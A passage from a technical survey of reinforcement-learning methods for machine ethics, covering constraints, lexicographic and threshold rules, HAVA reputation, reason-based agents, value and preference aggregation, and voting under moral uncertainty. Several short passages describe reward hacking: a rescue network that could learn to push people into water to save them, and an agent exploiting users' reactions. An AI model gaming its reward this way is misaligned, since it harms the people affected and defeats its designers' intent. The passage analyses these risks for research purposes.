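Designers can set a minimum c for the value and maximise the task subject to it:

maximise J_task(π) subject to J_value(π) ≥ c

The usual method trains the agent on R_task + λR_value, where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. The program raises λ when the value return is below c and lowers it when the return is above c, but never lets λ fall below zero.

Suppose the delivery robot's safety return must be at least 0. With λ = 0, the robot races through the crowd and gets a safety return of −0.72, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.71, the robot slows down among people and gets 0.54, which is more than required, so λ falls again. The best policy is a mixture that races through the crowd in three runs out of seven and slows down in the other four. Its average safety return is exactly 0, and its task return is 4.91, compared with 4.52 for always slowing down. *Computing the Exact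 Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for long-run average costs, that mixing two neighbouring policies requires randomness in only one state. For the robot, that state is the edge of the crowd.

With a minimum of 0, careful runs can offset reckless ones, which nobody who asked for that minimum wanted. Research on safe reinforcement learning avoids the problem by counting only harm and capping the average total per run. If racing among people counts as a harm of 1 and nothing else counts as harm, a cap of 0 forbids racing. A cap of 0.09 permits it in one run out of ten, since the discounted harm of racing is 0.9.

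The multiplier is itself a weight, so the method misses the same policies as a weighted sum. Suppose the value return must be at least 4 in the example with three policies. The policy (4, 4) beats (10, 0) only if λ is above 1.5, and it beats (0, 10) only if λ is below 0.67. No λ meets both conditions, so the program can never settle on (4, 4). Choosing (10, 0) 60% of the time and (0, 10) 40% of the time would do better, with average returns of (6, 4), but designers who need a deterministic policy have to use another algorithm. If no policy meets the minimum, λ keeps rising without limit.

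Constraints are rare in machine ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues listed three papers that used constrained or safe reinforcement learning and 13 that used several objectives.

### A strict order

Under a strict (lexicographic) order, the task only breaks ties between policies with the same value return. The delivery robot slows down only for the crowd, because driving slowly everywhere is no safer.

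Now suppose the safety score gives 0.01 for driving slowly on an empty block. Driving slowly everywhere then has a safety return of 0.558 instead of 0.54, so the robot drives slowly along the whole street. It loses 40% of its task return because of a 0.01 difference in the safety score, which could easily be a rounding error. Learning makes this worse because two estimated returns are almost never exactly equal. Without some tolerance for small differences, the task return would hardly ever affect what the robot does.

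Ethical embedding achieves the same order with a finite weight, but only for one environment at a time. With a weight of 1,000 on harm, an agent will accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm to gain one task point, because the expected loss is 0.1. An agent that follows a strict order refuses the gamble however small the chance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives axioms for such preferences and a condition under which no single reward can express them. It also proves that, under a strict order, some policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state, which is an advantage over constraints.

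*LPPG-RL* (2025) trains agents directly on strict priorities. It argues that weights need a lot of tuning, and that searching the Pareto-optimal policies for the right one requires too much computation as objectives are added. Training on strict priorities directly doesn't make them any more suitable for ordinary risks. A parked robot is usually safer than a moving one, so a robot that put safety strictly first might never move.

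### Good enough, then the task

A threshold τ makes the order less strict. Designers compare policies first by min(J_value, τ) and then by task return, so any value above τ is ignored. With τ = 0.5, both of the robot's slow policies reach the threshold, so task return determines the choice and the extra 0.01 has no effect. If no policy reaches τ, the rule selects the one that comes closest, whereas a constraint requiring J_value ≥ τ would have no solution. With τ = 4, the rule also selects (4, 4) from the three deterministic policies.

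The drawback is that the rule gives no credit for value above the threshold. It picks a policy with returns of (5, 4) over one with returns of (4.9, 9), giving up five points of value for a tenth of a point on the task.

It is also easy to write the rule so that it reverses the intended priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on a checklist of five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number of items it meets on the whole list. This was meant to put primary items first while still giving some guidance early in training. But an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items earns 7, while an idea that meets all nine items earns only 5. Meeting a fourth primary item would cut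 the first idea's reward from 7 to 4. Counting secondary items only *after* an idea passes the threshold would remove the incentive to stay below it.

### Choosing after seeing the options

Designers can also postpone choosing a trade-off between values and task until an algorithm has found the Pareto-optimal policies. People then pick a policy after seeing what each one achieves, so nobody has to set a weight or a minimum in advance. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that, whenever its user seems displeased, apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to another policy from the set.

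However, the menu may be incomplete, because many algorithms build it by trying one set of weights after another and would never find (4, 4). *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges this limitation in its own methods. Even a complete menu may be hard to use. The small firefighter problem had 50 Pareto-optimal policies for two values, and a fire chief could not tell from their returns alone that one of them injures the firefighter.

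### HAVA: a reputation that scales the task reward

*HAVA* multiplies the task reward by the agent's *reputation* instead of adding a separate value reward. Reputation is a number w between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the agent has followed two kinds of norms. Written norms, such as speed limits, are mandatory. If the agent chooses an action they forbid, the program carries out the closest permitted action instead. Social norms, such as how hard drivers usually accelerate, come from a model trained on examples of behaviour, and the agent is free to break them.

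For each kind of norm, the program measures the distance d between the agent's choice and the nearest acceptable action, and scores the choice as max(0, 1 − d/τ). Here τ is a tolerance. If τ is 1 km/h, a car going 0.4 km/h too fast scores 0.6. The lower of the two scores, δ, limits the new reputation:

w_new = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

A serious violation reduces w to 0 at once. Good behaviour restores it, slowly at first and then faster, and the speed depends on α. With α = 10, w rises from 0 to 0.001, 0.012, 0.134 and then 1 over four steps of good behaviour. With α = 0.1, recovery takes 45 steps.

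A positive task reward r becomes w × r. A negative reward becomes (2 − w) × r, so a penalty of −1 becomes −2 when w is 0. Multiplying negative rewards by w instead would remove the penalties for an agent with no reputation. A task reward of zero stays zero, so breaking a norm on such a step lowers only the agent's later rewards.

Reputation has to be part of the state because the same action in the same place can bring different rewards, depending on what the agent did earlier. Reputation also affects how much the agent risks by breaking a norm. A car with w = 1 risks most of its reward, while a car with w = 0 risks only a longer recovery, and its reputation can even rise while it misbehaves mildly. For example, with w = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the reputation of a car going 0.4 km/h too fast rises to about 0.11, because δ is still 0.6.

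In a small grid world, each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Crossing the lawn breaks a social norm. The table shows the returns of three routes, calculated with a discount factor of 0.99.

| α | Steps to recover | Worst lawn route | Milder lawn route | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

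Lowering α makes the route around the lawn the best one, and lowering it further does not change that route's return. But the large drops in the table occur because the robot reaches the goal soon after leaving the grass. Every step on the lawn reduces w to 0, so the reward at the goal depends only on how long ago the robot left the grass. A robot with farther to go after the lawn could cross it and lose little reward, unless the designers lowered α again.

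In the main experiment, a car in a traffic simulator had to cross a junction where another vehicle had priority. The task reward favoured speed. The written norms were a limit of 50 km/h and the simulator's rules for avoiding crashes. The social norms came from simulated drivers, who took 217 to 225 time steps. With α at 10 or 0.5, the car finished too early, after about 200 steps. With α = 0.1, it took 225 on average, and its speed differed from the drivers' by a mean of 0.8 km/h. A statistical test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.42), but this does not show that they behave alike.

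Two further experiments each removed one kind of norm. With written norms only, the car accelerated abruptly to avoid having to wait and finished in about 150 steps. With social norms only, it accelerated like the drivers but then crossed without giving way, and finished in about 160. The simulator did not enforce safety rules on this second car, so its dangerous crossing is better evidence that the filter matters than that reputation does. The method also doesn't distinguish good habits from bad ones, so the car can do something antisocial without losing reputation if it is legal and drivers in the data often do it.

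### An older method: switching between two policies

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses separate Pac-Man policies for the task and the norm. The first learned to score points and averaged 1,676 per game. The second learned from demonstrations that avoided eating ghosts, and averaged 1,269 points and only 0.03 ghosts eaten per game. A program called the orchestrator chose between the two policies at every step. It learned to use the first while ghosts were inedible and the second whenever Pac-Man could eat them.

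People could always see which policy was in control. But the orchestrator learned its choices from a weighted sum, and its behaviour was very sensitive to the weight. The agent ate many ghosts when the norm's weight was 0.215 and almost none when it was 0.22. Later work on the same game, such as *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), replaced the demonstrations with written norms and a theorem prover.

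### Reasons instead of moral rewards

Some researchers doubt that rewards can represent moral reasons at all. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that reasons come in different kinds and should not be treated as just numbers that can always be added up. In their example, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child. Saving the child takes priority, but the promise is still a reason, and it explains why the person feels the need to apologise. Keeping rewards separate answers part of the objection, because a list of rewards still records the promise, whereas a single total does not.

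*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, develops an alternative first proposed in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024). The agent learns rules that connect facts to duties. For example, if someone is in the water, the agent must rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. When the agent acts wrongly, a *moral judge* names the duty it neglected and the fact behind that duty. The agent adds a rule connecting the two and ranks it above the rules it had followed. When the agent has a duty not to do something, it rules out actions that would violate that duty and carries on with its task. When it has a duty to achieve something, a neural network trained for that purpose takes control.

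Dargasz tested this on a small grid where an agent delivers a parcel across a narrow bridge. One person walks over the bridge, and another walks along the shore and may fall into the water. A program acted as the judge and taught the agent to prioritize rescuing someone over not pushing someone. Dargasz also trained an agent with ethical embedding and ran each agent 1,000 times.

| | Agent with reasons | Agent with rewards |
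|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with reasons pushed someone 44 times, as often as it detected a conflict between its duties. The agent with rewards waited one step for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time. It had also learned where the person would fall in and went there beforehand, whereas the agent with reasons often delivered its parcel before anyone fell.

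Dargasz sees this as overfitting, because the agent had learned how long a person could stay afloat on this particular map. When an agent is trained with rewards, the point at which it switches from waiting to rushing also depends on numbers that nobody chose for moral reasons, so its behaviour could suddenly change if the chance of drowning rose from 10% to 11% per step. The agent with reasons always rushes. In 1,000 runs that began with the two duties in conflict, it made 761 rescues when the chance of drowning was 10% per step and 413 when it was 30%, and it pushed someone about 450 times in each case. Dargasz did not test an agent with rewards in these runs, arguing that ethical embedding does not apply to random environments. But the published examples of ethical embedding include pedestrians who choose their crossing at random.

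Defenders of reward can reply that nobody on the original map needed to be pushed, and that their agent learned this. Dargasz accepts that training on maps with varied drowning times could prevent the overfitting. The conflicts also arise partly from the design of the agent with reasons. Only the action that its rescue network selects counts as fulfilling the duty to rescue, so waiting for a step breaks that duty even if it does no harm. Dargasz suggests setting a threshold for a good-enough rescue, which would let the agent wait.

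The design still uses a reward to train the rescue network. Dargasz warns that rewarding each rescue could teach the network to push people into the water and then save them. The network therefore gets its reward only when nobody is left in the water, at which point the training run ends.

The agent with reasons is easier to repair, though. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both agents did badly: the agent with reasons made 99 rescues in 396 runs, and the agent with rewards made 61 in 791. The agent with reasons needed only a new rescue network, while the agent with rewards needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map with four people, the agent with reasons made 568 rescues in 577 runs, but the weight for the agent with rewards was still being calculated after two hours.

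### Comparing the methods

| Method | Guarantee, if training succeeds | What it needs | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Average value return meets the minimum, if any policy can | Value reward and a minimum | The minimum and the final λ |
| Strict order | No loss of value for the sake of the task | Value reward that is accurate even for tiny differences | The order |
| Threshold, then task | Value return reaches τ, or comes as close as possible | Value reward and τ | The threshold |
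| Choice from the Pareto front | None until people choose | One reward per value, much computation, and people to choose | The returns of every option |
| *HAVA* | The agent obeys the written norms at every step | Written norms, examples of behaviour, τ and α | The written norms and the reputation, but not the learned norms |
| Policy switching | None | Demonstrations and a weight | Which policy is in control |
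| Reason-based agent | The agent follows its highest-ranked duties at every step | Labelled facts, a judge's feedback, and rewards for each skill | The reasons behind each action |

The first three methods guarantee only averages over many runs, so a single run can be terrible even when the average is good. A ban on racing through crowds therefore belongs in a filter that checks every action, if the designers can list the forbidden actions. A threshold or a choice between policies is better suited to values such as comfort, where small losses are acceptable.

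## Weighing values and people against each other

Most ways of combining several values require someone to say how much each matters, usually by giving it a weight. But weights don't determine a choice until someone has also fixed the units of the scores.

### What a weight of 2 means

The earlier route example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows why. In it, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The efficiency score is the negative of travel time, and the sustainability score is the negative of fuel use.

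| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 | Same weights, efficiency scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.2 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −9.6 |

With the original scores, the driver takes the motorway. If the designers measure time in units half as long, every efficiency score doubles and the driver goes through the city, although neither the roads nor the driver's priorities have changed. Multiplying the efficiency scores by anything above 4/3 reverses the choice. Dividing the weights by their sum, so that they become 2/3 and 1/3, doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks both totals by the same factor.

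The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between the values. With a weight of 2 on time and 1 on fuel, the driver would burn up to two units of fuel to save one unit of time. The city route saves 0.3 units of time, worth 0.6 units of fuel, but burns 0.8 more units of fuel, so it scores lower. Designers will therefore learn more if they ask how much extra fuel someone would burn to arrive ten minutes earlier, rather than which value matters more.

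### Putting every score on the same scale

Montes and Sierra limited all scores to the range from −1 to 1 so that people could compare values. Whether this works depends on how the scores get into that range.

One way to rescale the scores is to give the worst available option −1 and the best 1 on each value. With only two routes, the city then scores 1 for efficiency and −1 for sustainability, and the motorway scores the reverse. Weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability give the city a total of 1 and the motorway −1. Adding a long detour with original scores of −6 for efficiency and −1.6 for sustainability reverses this ranking, even though nobody would take the detour because the motorway is better on both values. The detour stretches the efficiency range from 0.3 to 4.2, which lifts the motorway's rescaled efficiency score from −1 to 0.86. The motorway's total rises to 2.71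 while the city's stays at 1, so the driver switches to the motorway.

Montes and Sierra's own formulas don't have this problem, because they score each state without looking at the alternatives. Even so, two scores with the same range on paper can behave very differently in practice. In their simulated society of taxpayers, they searched for the best tax system four times, each time with a different target:

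| Target of the search | Equality | Fairness | Average | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 0.34 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

(The product column averages the product over many runs, so it differs slightly from the product of the two averages.)

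Fairness scores vary by 1.21 across the four systems and equality scores by only 0.35, so with equal weights fairness has much more influence on the choice. The first tax system has the highest weighted average only if equality gets almost five times the weight of fairness. A common range removes the arbitrary choice of units, such as minutes or hours, but someone must still decide how much of one value to trade for another.

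### The average, the minimum and the product

Of these four systems, the third is best by the average and the product, and the fourth is best by the minimum. The choice of rule affects who ends up rich or poor. Under the system for equality alone, most tax evaders end up as the richest members. The system for fairness pushes evaders down but also impoverishes many people who paid their taxes. The fourth system splits the population into two groups, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, and puts all the evaders in the poorer group.

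Montes and Sierra also use the minimum to measure whether values are compatible. Two values are *compatible* to degree d under a set of norms if the average score for each is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree −0.28 under the first tax system and 0.74 under the last. Because the degree depends on the norms as well as the values, a low number may only mean that nobody has yet found norms that score well on both.

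The minimum protects the lowest-scoring value, but gains in the other values don't change it. It also depends on where each score has its zero. Subtracting 0.2 from every fairness score would not change any choice based on the average. But it would lower the minimum from 0.74 to 0.54 under the last system and only from 0.71 to 0.68 under the third, so the third would then have the higher minimum. This matters because the zero of the fairness score is hard to defend, as the untaxed society's −0.59 showed.

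The result also depends on whether you take the minimum across values before or after averaging over runs. Suppose a tax system scores 1 on equality and −1 on fairness in half of its runs, and the reverse in the other half. Both averages are 0, so their minimum is 0, but the minimum in each run is −1. Montes and Sierra take the minimum of the averages, which would hide the low score in every run.

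Their product rule multiplies the two scores and makes the result negative if both are negative. They chose it because both scores must be high for the product to be high. But the rule fails badly when one score is negative. If equality is stuck at −0.5, raising fairness from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the combined score from −0.05 to −0.45, and the best an agent can do is hold fairness at exactly 0. This did no harm in the tax search, which found a system where both scores were positive, but a learning agent that started in an unequal society would be rewarded for avoiding fairness.

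### Combining people as well as values

When several people each judge several values, designers can merge each person's values into one judgement and then combine those judgements across people, or they can find the group's view of each value and then combine those views. Sierra and colleagues point out that the two orders can give different results.

Suppose two residents judge a new street layout. Ana gives it 0.8 for safety and −0.4 for comfort, and Ben gives it −0.4 for safety and 0.8 for comfort. The designers use the minimum to combine values and the average to combine people. If they combine the values first, each resident's overall score is −0.4, so the group's average is also −0.4 and the street is left alone. If they combine the people first, the group's average is 0.2 for each value, so the minimum is 0.2 and the street gets rebuilt.

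Sierra and colleagues note that plain averages give the same result whether values or people are averaged first, and add that other averages would too. For weighted averages, that holds only if everybody uses the same weights. If Ana puts 90% of her weight on safety and Ben puts 90% of his on comfort, each resident's total is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.68, and so is the group's average. Averaging the people first gives 0.2 for each value, and no choice of weights can then raise the total above 0.2, because that averaging loses the information that each resident likes the layout on the value they care about.

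Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, offer a family of rules for merging people. Each person supplies two things: scores for how praiseworthy it is to do or not do each action under each value, and numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly they prefer one value to another, where 0.5 means indifference. For each of these numbers, the method looks for a consensus x close to the people's own numbers xᵢ. For a single number, it minimises

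Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|ᵖ

where wᵢ is person i's influence and p is a number of at least 1 that the designers choose. Suppose five people with equal influence say how strongly they prefer privacy to convenience, and answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1.

| p | Consensus | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | The median |
| 2 | 0.7 | The mean |
| ∞ | 0.5 | The midpoint between the two extremes |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first rule utilitarian and the last egalitarian, because the last keeps the most dissatisfied person as close to the consensus as possible. In the example, the egalitarian rule produces a consensus of indifference, although four of the five people clearly prefer privacy. It also rewards exaggeration, since the dissenter could pull the consensus down to 0.45 by answering 0. As p grows towards infinity, the influence weights lose their effect, so if each answer came from a country,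 a country of 400,000 people would count as much as one of 80 million.

The method first merges people's judgements of actions, then separately merges their preferences between values. As in Ana and Ben's case, this loses information about which people hold which view of a value and how much they care about that value.

### What Harsanyi's and Arrow's theorems imply

Two famous theorems limit how a group can form a joint view, and they apply to different kinds of information.

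The economist John Harsanyi proved the first in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one gamble to another whenever all its members do, no weight needs to be negative. An agent that maximises expected return also ranks gambles by expected utility, with the return as the utility. So designers who want one return to serve several people, and never to go against a preference they all share, have to use something equivalent to a weighted sum.

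Scoring outcomes by the minimum of people's utilities leads to one of two problems, depending on when the minimum is taken. Suppose a coin toss gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails, while a safe option gives each of them 0.4. Both prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each. An agent that maximises the expected value of the minimum picks the safe option against both their preferences, because one of them always ends up with 0 after the toss. An agent that maximises the minimum of their expected utilities picks the toss, but it values the toss at 0.5 and each of its two outcomes at 0, which is inconsistent with ranking options by expected utility.

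Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights or require them to be equal. The numbers that represent a person's choices have no natural unit, so doubling Ana's utilities and halving her weight changes nothing. The theorem also doesn't require anyone to add up *values*. To apply it to values, designers would have to accept that two policies are equally good if they have the same average score on every value. Someone who wants safety to stay above a minimum in every run would reject that.

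Some also reject the theorem's conditions when it is used to weigh people against each other. If Ana and Ben both need the only dose of a medicine, a sum with equal weights gives the same score to giving it to Ana and to tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rankings. With at least two people and three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet these conditions:

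- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No single member's ranking always decides.

The version of ethical embedding for several values starts from a society's ranking of them, but majority voting may not produce one. Suppose Ana ranks safety first, then comfort, then speed. Ben ranks comfort, speed, safety, and Carmen ranks speed, safety, comfort. Two of the three put safety above comfort, two put comfort above speed, and two put speed above safety, so the majority preferences form a cycle and give no ranking. The consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues can contain the same cycle, because with p = 1 and yes-or-no preferences, the median for each pair of values is the majority's view.

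Groups can still agree under Arrow's theorem, since many sets of rankings cause no trouble. The theorem also doesn't rule out adding up scores, because scores contain more information than rankings. A sum breaks the second condition as worded, since it also depends on how much better each member finds one option than the other. But if everyone's scores are on one scale, the group's ranking of two options still depends only on the members' scores for those two. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains, even with scores, if each person's numbers have their own arbitrary unit and zero. Rescaling each person's scores to the range of the available options does produce a group ranking, but other options can then affect it, just as the unused detour changed the driver's route.

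### One meaning, several groups

If each person has their own assistant, a group may not need a single compromise, because the assistants can follow different weights. In their paper on the value systems of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn one score for each value, shared by everybody, sort people into groups, and learn a set of weights and a policy for each group.

The program starts with a fixed set of comparisons in which each person says which of two trajectories is better for each value and which is better overall. It then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall choices and adjusting the scores and weights to fit the comparisons better. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, and occasionally collects people's comparisons of trajectories the policy has produced.

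Three measures describe the result. *Coherence*, introduced earlier, is the average agreement between the learned scores and people's judgements of single values. *Representativeness* is the average share of comparisons on which a group's weights lead to the same overall choice as a member's. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if two groups want nearly the same thing.

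The tests used simulated people in two familiar settings. Firefighters had 15 people with five sets of weights on professionalism and proximity, and the car environment had 28 people with 14 sets of weights on achievement, safety and comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared the method with a version that learns only from the fixed collection, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm in which people can be asked to judge by weights that are not their own. The table shows averages over ten repetitions. The utility loss is the largest loss, across the true sets of weights, from using whichever of the groups' policies is best for that set.

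| | Fixed collection only | PbMORL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Firefighters: utility loss | 46.7 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| Car: representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Car: coherence for comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Car: utility loss | 18.6 | 1.78 | 1.52 |

The most useful result, in the first column, is that the scores and weights learned from the fixed collection in Firefighters predicted 91.5% of people's choices, yet the policies trained on them were useless. The trained agent behaved in ways that the collection did not cover, and the learned scores were wrong for that behaviour. Asking about the agent's own behaviour fixed most of this problem.

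The new method found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, and four to six groups for the car's 14 sets of weights. Its conciseness was only 0.049 and 0.044, so its most similar groups disagreed on about one comparison in twenty. The version with the fixed collection scored higher on conciseness in both settings, but this was largely because it found too few groups.

The car results are weaker than they look. All the simulated people meant the same thing by comfort, so perfect coherence was possible, but the learned comfort score still disagreed with them on a quarter of the comparisons. The weights are also hard to interpret on their own. People said only which trajectory was better, not by how much, and this does little to determine the scale of each learned score, so a group with a weight of 0.6 on safety in one repetition may have the same preferences as a group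 with 0.4 in another.

An average can also hide a badly served minority. If a group's weights match 95 people on 99% of comparisons and the other five on only half, representativeness is still 0.97. When people share an agent, grouping only postpones the problem of weighing them against each other. A delivery robot can drive down a street at only one speed, even if its residents have different weights.

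### When nobody knows which moral theory is right

Designers can also be unsure which moral theory should supply the scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct. The designer might set the credences from personal belief or a survey of the people affected.

When theories share a scale, Ecoffet and Lehman accept multiplying each theory's reward by its credence and adding the results. Without a shared scale, it isn't clear how many utilitarian points equal one broken duty, and a theory could have more influence just because its rewards are bigger numbers. They therefore look for rules that make each theory's influence proportional to its credence, whatever the size of its rewards.

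In *Nash voting*, each theory has a learner that votes for and against actions on the theory's behalf. All learners start a run with the same budget, and voting uses it up. The program multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory, adds the results for each action, and carries out the action with the highest total. Each learner learns by trial and error when to use its budget.

*Variance voting* rules out tactical voting. The program takes each theory's expected return for every action, subtracts the average over the actions, and divides by the typical spread of that theory's returns across the states the agent visits. It then weights the results by the credence in each theory and picks the action with the highest sum. Ordinary Q-learning can't supply these expected returns because it would assume, for each theory, that the agent follows that theory alone from the next step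 on. The program has to estimate each theory's expected return when the agent keeps following the compromise.

Ecoffet and Lehman tried the schemes in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which an agent can save several people from a runaway trolley by harming someone else. A simplified case with made-up numbers shows how the schemes differ. The trolley will kill either two people or ten, with equal probability, unless the agent diverts it, which kills one person. Each death counts −1 under the utilitarian theory, while under the deontological theory diverting the trolley counts −1 and doing nothing counts 0. The table gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts the trolley.

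| Rule | Two people in danger | Ten people in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Weighted sum, deontological rewards times 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Nash voting | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance voting | 0.86 | 0.42 |

The first two rows again show the dependence on units. Under Nash voting, the number of people in danger makes no difference, because each run contains one decision and both learners use their whole budget on it. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw *stakes insensitivity*. Variance voting responds to the stakes only because the agent encounters both cases. If ten people were in danger every time, dividing by the spread would cancel the stakes, and the threshold would be 0.50.

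Nash voting also has trouble with compromises. Suppose the agent can do nothing, divert the trolley, or push a bystander in front of it. The utilitarian returns are −10, −2 and −1, and the deontological returns are 0, −1 and −10. Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under both theories, but Nash voting can't select it because it isn't the best under either. Variance voting selects it when the two theories have equal credence.

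Irrelevant options can change the result of variance voting. Suppose doing nothing has a utilitarian return of −3 and a deontological return of 0, while diverting the trolley has a return of −1 under both theories. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, and no other decisions to affect the spread, the agent diverts the trolley. If the agent can also blow up a bridge, with a utilitarian return of −50 and a deontological return of −2, it does nothing instead. Both theories rank blowing up the bridge last, but adding it widens the utilitarian spread so much that the utilitarian difference between the first two actions becomes tiny by comparison.

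In the grid worlds, Ecoffet and Lehman found Nash voting more resistant to such options. They suspect, without proof, that it meets Arrow's condition about irrelevant alternatives but can go against a unanimous preference. It was also hard to train because the learners often failed to settle into stable strategies. A learner might also steer the agent into situations where another theory has a lot to lose, to make that theory use up its budget, but this has not been tested.

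Variance voting seems the better choice when the set of available actions is stable, because Nash voting's insensitivity to the number of deaths is hard to accept. When the set changes, designers should test whether adding a terrible option changes the agent's choice.

### Changing the weights after deployment

The right weights can differ between users and change over time. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that switches to another learned policy when its user seems displeased. The agent starts a new user on a default policy, watches for reactions such as a facial expression or a sound, and estimates which objective caused the reaction. It can move to a neighbouring policy instead of jumping across the whole set, which is slower but less startling. It also keeps a profile for each user and uses their average to improve the default.

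Harland and colleagues report no experiment with this design, and the hard part is telling what the user is reacting to. A passenger who groans after a bump at the end of a late journey may be annoyed by the bump or the delay. One formula they suggest multiplies the strength of the reaction by how far each objective fell from the user's ideal, then subtracts a threshold. With this formula, a neutral reaction still shifts every preference by the threshold, so the weights would drift even while the user was content. Adjustments smaller than the threshold should be set to zero instead.

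Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent corrects itself only after it has done something unwelcome, and they suggest adding explanations and ways to make amends. They also warn that an agent judging its alignment from reactions may learn to exploit that signal.

For language models, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, give each user a *moral profile*, a list of numbers for how strongly the user holds the values of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They train five copies of a model, one for each value. Another model then writes the final reply from the five copies' answers and the user's profile.

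The copies learned to satisfy the classifiers that rewarded them. The care model's answers passed its classifier 97% of the time, up from 75% before training. The evidence for the combined system is weaker. Dognin and colleagues found that its replies shared more words and phrases with reference answers than the comparison models' replies did, but only the combined system had been trained to reproduce answers from the same dataset. Shared wording is also weak evidence that a user who cares twice as much about loyalty gets a reply that reflects it. The paper defines the goal as a weighted sum of the five rewards, but the last stage of training doesn't optimise that sum.

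### Who should set the weights

*Finding our common moral values* (2025) argues that the way to combine value systems should depend on the alignment problem at hand. It can also depend on whom a choice affects. A passenger can reasonably choose between a smooth ride and a fast one, because the passenger is the one who feels the bumps or arrives late. But if an agent learns how much weight to give pedestrians' safety from the passenger's reactions, it learns from someone in a hurry and gets no feedback from pedestrians. That weight should come from a process that includes pedestrians, and the passenger's settings should not be able to change it.

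Such a process still leaves choices that people rarely see as moral. Someone has to pick the units, the zero of each score and the order of aggregation, and the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues also requires picking p and each person's influence. Few citizens could say whether p should be 1 or infinity, but they could say whether they would rather live under the tax system where evaders end up richest or the one that impoverishes many honest taxpayers. Designers can use such answers to choose the rule.

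## What happens when the agent optimises an imperfect score

The equality score in the tax society depends only on relative differences in wealth, so it is a perfect 1 if a disaster leaves everyone with the same tiny amount. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, when people become more equal but nobody becomes better off. The fairness score has a similar gap, since it is perfect when all ten tax evaders are in the poorest group, however much they owed, and it does not account for the other 30 people in that group.

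Destitution was not possible in the simulation, because the common fund returned everything it collected to the agents with 5% added. The norms Montes and Sierra found still show what each score leaves out.

| | Best norms for equality | Best norms for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
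| Chance of catching an evader at each step | 44% | 45% |
| Fine, as a share of wealth | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |

Under the equality norms, all groups pay fairly similar rates and most get similar shares back, which shrinks the gaps between them. Most evaders end up richest because those who escape detection pay nothing and still collect a share.

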